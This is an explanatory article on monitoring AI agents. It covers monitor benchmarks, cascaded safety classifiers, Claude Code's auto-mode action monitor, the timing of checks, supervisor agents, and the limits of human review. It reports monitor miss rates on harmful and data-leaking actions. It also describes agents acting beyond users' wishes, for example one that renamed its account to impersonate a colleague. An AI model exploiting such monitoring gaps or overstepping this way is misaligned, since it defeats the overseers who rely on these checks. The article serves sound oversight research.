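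*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 samples and found a consistent trade-off between missed misbehaviour and false alarms. Training a small model on 153,581 further examples mostly improved its detection of misbehaviour similar to those examples and didn't reliably help it detect new kinds.

Half of the samples in that benchmark contain misbehaviour, so the share of alarms that are correct on it would be a misleading guide to deployment. On such a test, 95% of alarms from the first monitor in the worked example would be correct, but in deployment only about one in 5,600 would be. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the two error rates separately.

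Even an extremely fast monitor may not be worth running. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a set of fixed rules that takes about seven millionths of a second per transcript and withholds suspicious answers. The rules reduced wrong answers mainly by withholding many answers, and did no better than withholding the same number at random.

Resources may be better spent on diverse monitors than on extra computing. Pramod and colleagues cite a finding by Koran and colleagues that combining three different monitors brings 2.4 times the gain of combining three copies of the same monitor.

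### Two systems in production

Anthropic's classifiers for blocking dangerous answers show how much computing a good first stage can save, though they read conversations about subjects such as chemical and biological weapons rather than the actions of agents. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later versions. In the table, the first version's computing requirement is 100.

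| System | Cost | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in series | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the first classifier cost about a third as much per input as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Because it read all of the traffic, it accounted for 77% of the total cost. Much of the saving over the single classifier came from newer models and better engineering. By the paper's figures, the new second classifier alone was three times cheaper than the old single classifier, so putting a cheaper classifier in front of it cut the cost by a further factor of about 1.8.

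The fourth system replaces the first classifier with a *probe*, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the model produces anyway while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about eight billion. In a month of trials on real traffic, the probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged and refused 0.05%.

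Adding a stage didn't noticeably weaken the protection, but the last three rates in the table are based on only two, five and one discovered weaknesses. In the fourth system, the probe's score still counts for 55% of the final score on the exchanges it passes on, so the second classifier can't fully override it and the system isn't a pure series. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe and classifier worked well.

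Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a monitor for actions. By default it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users grew tired of this and stopped paying close attention to what they approved. In auto mode, as InfoQ (2026) describes it, a two-stage classifier evaluates each proposed action before it runs. gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's test results:

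| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

These results follow the same pattern as the worked example. The second stage upheld about 5% of the false alarms, 89% of the real alarms about overreaching actions and 96% of those about leaks. The 17% rests on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

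A false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action also adds up over a long session. If the errors are independent, a session of 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. The first stage alone would raise an average of 17 false alarms in such a session.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the monitor blocked actions at the same rate however long a session lasted. It also suggests that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than asking the user does. That comparison leaves out any harm Anthropic's safety systems missed, because a model graded only sessions from May and June 2026 that those systems had already flagged. The security company Backslash Security compares the monitor's 17% miss rate with a person who approves 93% of requests without reading them. But a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless, since nearly all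 requests are harmless. In the worked example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.999% of actions.

### Blocking an action or checking it later

A check that blocks an action can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for it, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A check that runs after the action causes no delay and can take the whole task into account. It is enough when someone can undo the damage, but not when the damage is permanent, as with leaked data.

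Pramod and colleagues measure timing by marking the period in each harmful transcript from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. This period typically lasts two messages with planted instructions and ten with split tasks, so a monitor that checks every tenth message would usually be too late to catch planted instructions.

Monitors often raised alarms too early and rarely too late. On split tasks, the best-timed Gemma monitor raised its first alarm within the period in 38% of harmful transcripts, before it in 52% and after it in 2%, and raised no alarm in 8%. Early alarms aren't necessarily mistakes. Of the 21 the researchers examined, 18 concerned preparations such as drafting a deceptive email. Such an alarm is useful evidence for a later review, but blocking at that point stops an agent that hasn't yet done anything harmful and might still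 refuse. When the researchers changed the transcripts so that the agent refused, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of them with most models.

Early checks can prevent many later errors. Gurram changed one detail in an agent's first tool call, such as the city in a weather query, and compared the result with an unaltered run of the same task. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The models tested were mostly older ones, but the experiment isolates the effect of a single early mistake.

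In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the typical fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median delay before a fault became visible was two thirds of the run. An agent or tool noticed something wrong in 31% of runs, but no response removed the fault. Because every run failed, the study can't show how often noticing an error helps. Restoring the agent to its state before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

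It is also hard to work out afterwards which step went wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentSoV* that two recent methods identify the faulty step in at most 21–43% of failed runs, depending on the method and the type of run. They propose modelling how errors spread between stages of a task, then using the model to choose which outputs to monitor on a limited budget.

Developers can save time by holding only those actions that affect the outside world until they have been checked. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its last 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of the run's 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. Checking those two would have been enough to catch both mistakes,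 and a slower monitor could have noticed later that the agent was stuck.

### Teams with a supervising agent

Another way to supervise agents is to put one of them in charge of the others. The table shows the overhead this added in Kim and colleagues' comparison of agent teams, averaged over six sets of tasks.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Tasks solved | Errors from poor coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
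| One agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | – |
| Separate agents | 11.4 | 37.0% | 0% |
| Agents under a coordinator | 27.7 | 46.3% | 1.8% |
| Agents that confer with one another | 26.1 | 47.7% | 3.2% |
| Coordinator and conferring | 44.3 | 45.2% | 12.4% |

On average, the coordinator made up for the losses from splitting the work among separate agents, but the team did no better than one agent alone. The team used almost four times as many turns as the single agent with the same number of tokens, so it had about 170 tokens per turn instead of 670. Teams rarely helped when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks.

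Turns also grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues' curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, though they fitted it to averages for much smaller teams.

Supervision did reduce some errors. Separate agents overlooked information they already had in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% under a coordinator. But the separate agents were a weak comparison, because the system joined their answers without checking or comparing them. The coordinator also assigned the work, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from supervision and how much from better planning.

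Kim and colleagues measured error amplification at 17.2 for separate agents and 4.4 under a coordinator. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, this measure did not significantly predict success by itself.

A strong supervisor may matter less than strong workers. In all three model families tested, teams with capable workers and a weaker coordinator outscored teams with the reverse on web-browsing tasks.

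### How many alarms people can review

In the example of a million actions, the second monitor reduces detection from 90% to 81% only if people can review all 50,000 alarms from the first monitor. The next table shows the share of harmful actions that people would find with different amounts of review time. It assumes that a third monitor has the same error rates as the second, that people recognise every harmful action they examine, and that they choose alarms at random when there are too many to review.

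| Monitors in series | Alarms for people | Found with time for 50,000 reviews | Found with time for 1,000 | Found with time for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 90% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 81% | 80% | 8% |
| 3 | 27 | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The best number of monitors is therefore one, two or three, depending on how much people can review. Adding a fourth would lower detection to 66%, because three already reduce the alarms to a number people can handle. If people with limited time reviewed the most suspicious alarms first, they would find more than the table shows, and fewer monitors might be enough.

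Reviewers also make mistakes, and may make more as they rely on automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents erodes the skills needed to do it. Agents produce plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than a person can follow, and people who rarely need to intervene lose track of what is happening. Experienced programmers, for instance, may trust an agent's plan to show what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues draw partly on studies of other kinds of automation and on users' own reports, so they don't establish how quickly reviewers of agents get worse. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and building pauses into the software. Rotation and pauses reduce the number of alarms each person reviews, so a developer would need more reviewers or another monitor.

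*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the volume of AI output may overwhelm oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. In leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown while human review comments per line have fallen. The paper quotes Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

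One proposal is to audit a sample of the work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or code and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. Sampling keeps the number of reviews manageable, but it is better at finding widespread problems than rare ones. If one contribution in ten has a problem that an audit would reveal, 50 random audits have about a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 5,000 does, the chance falls to about 1%.
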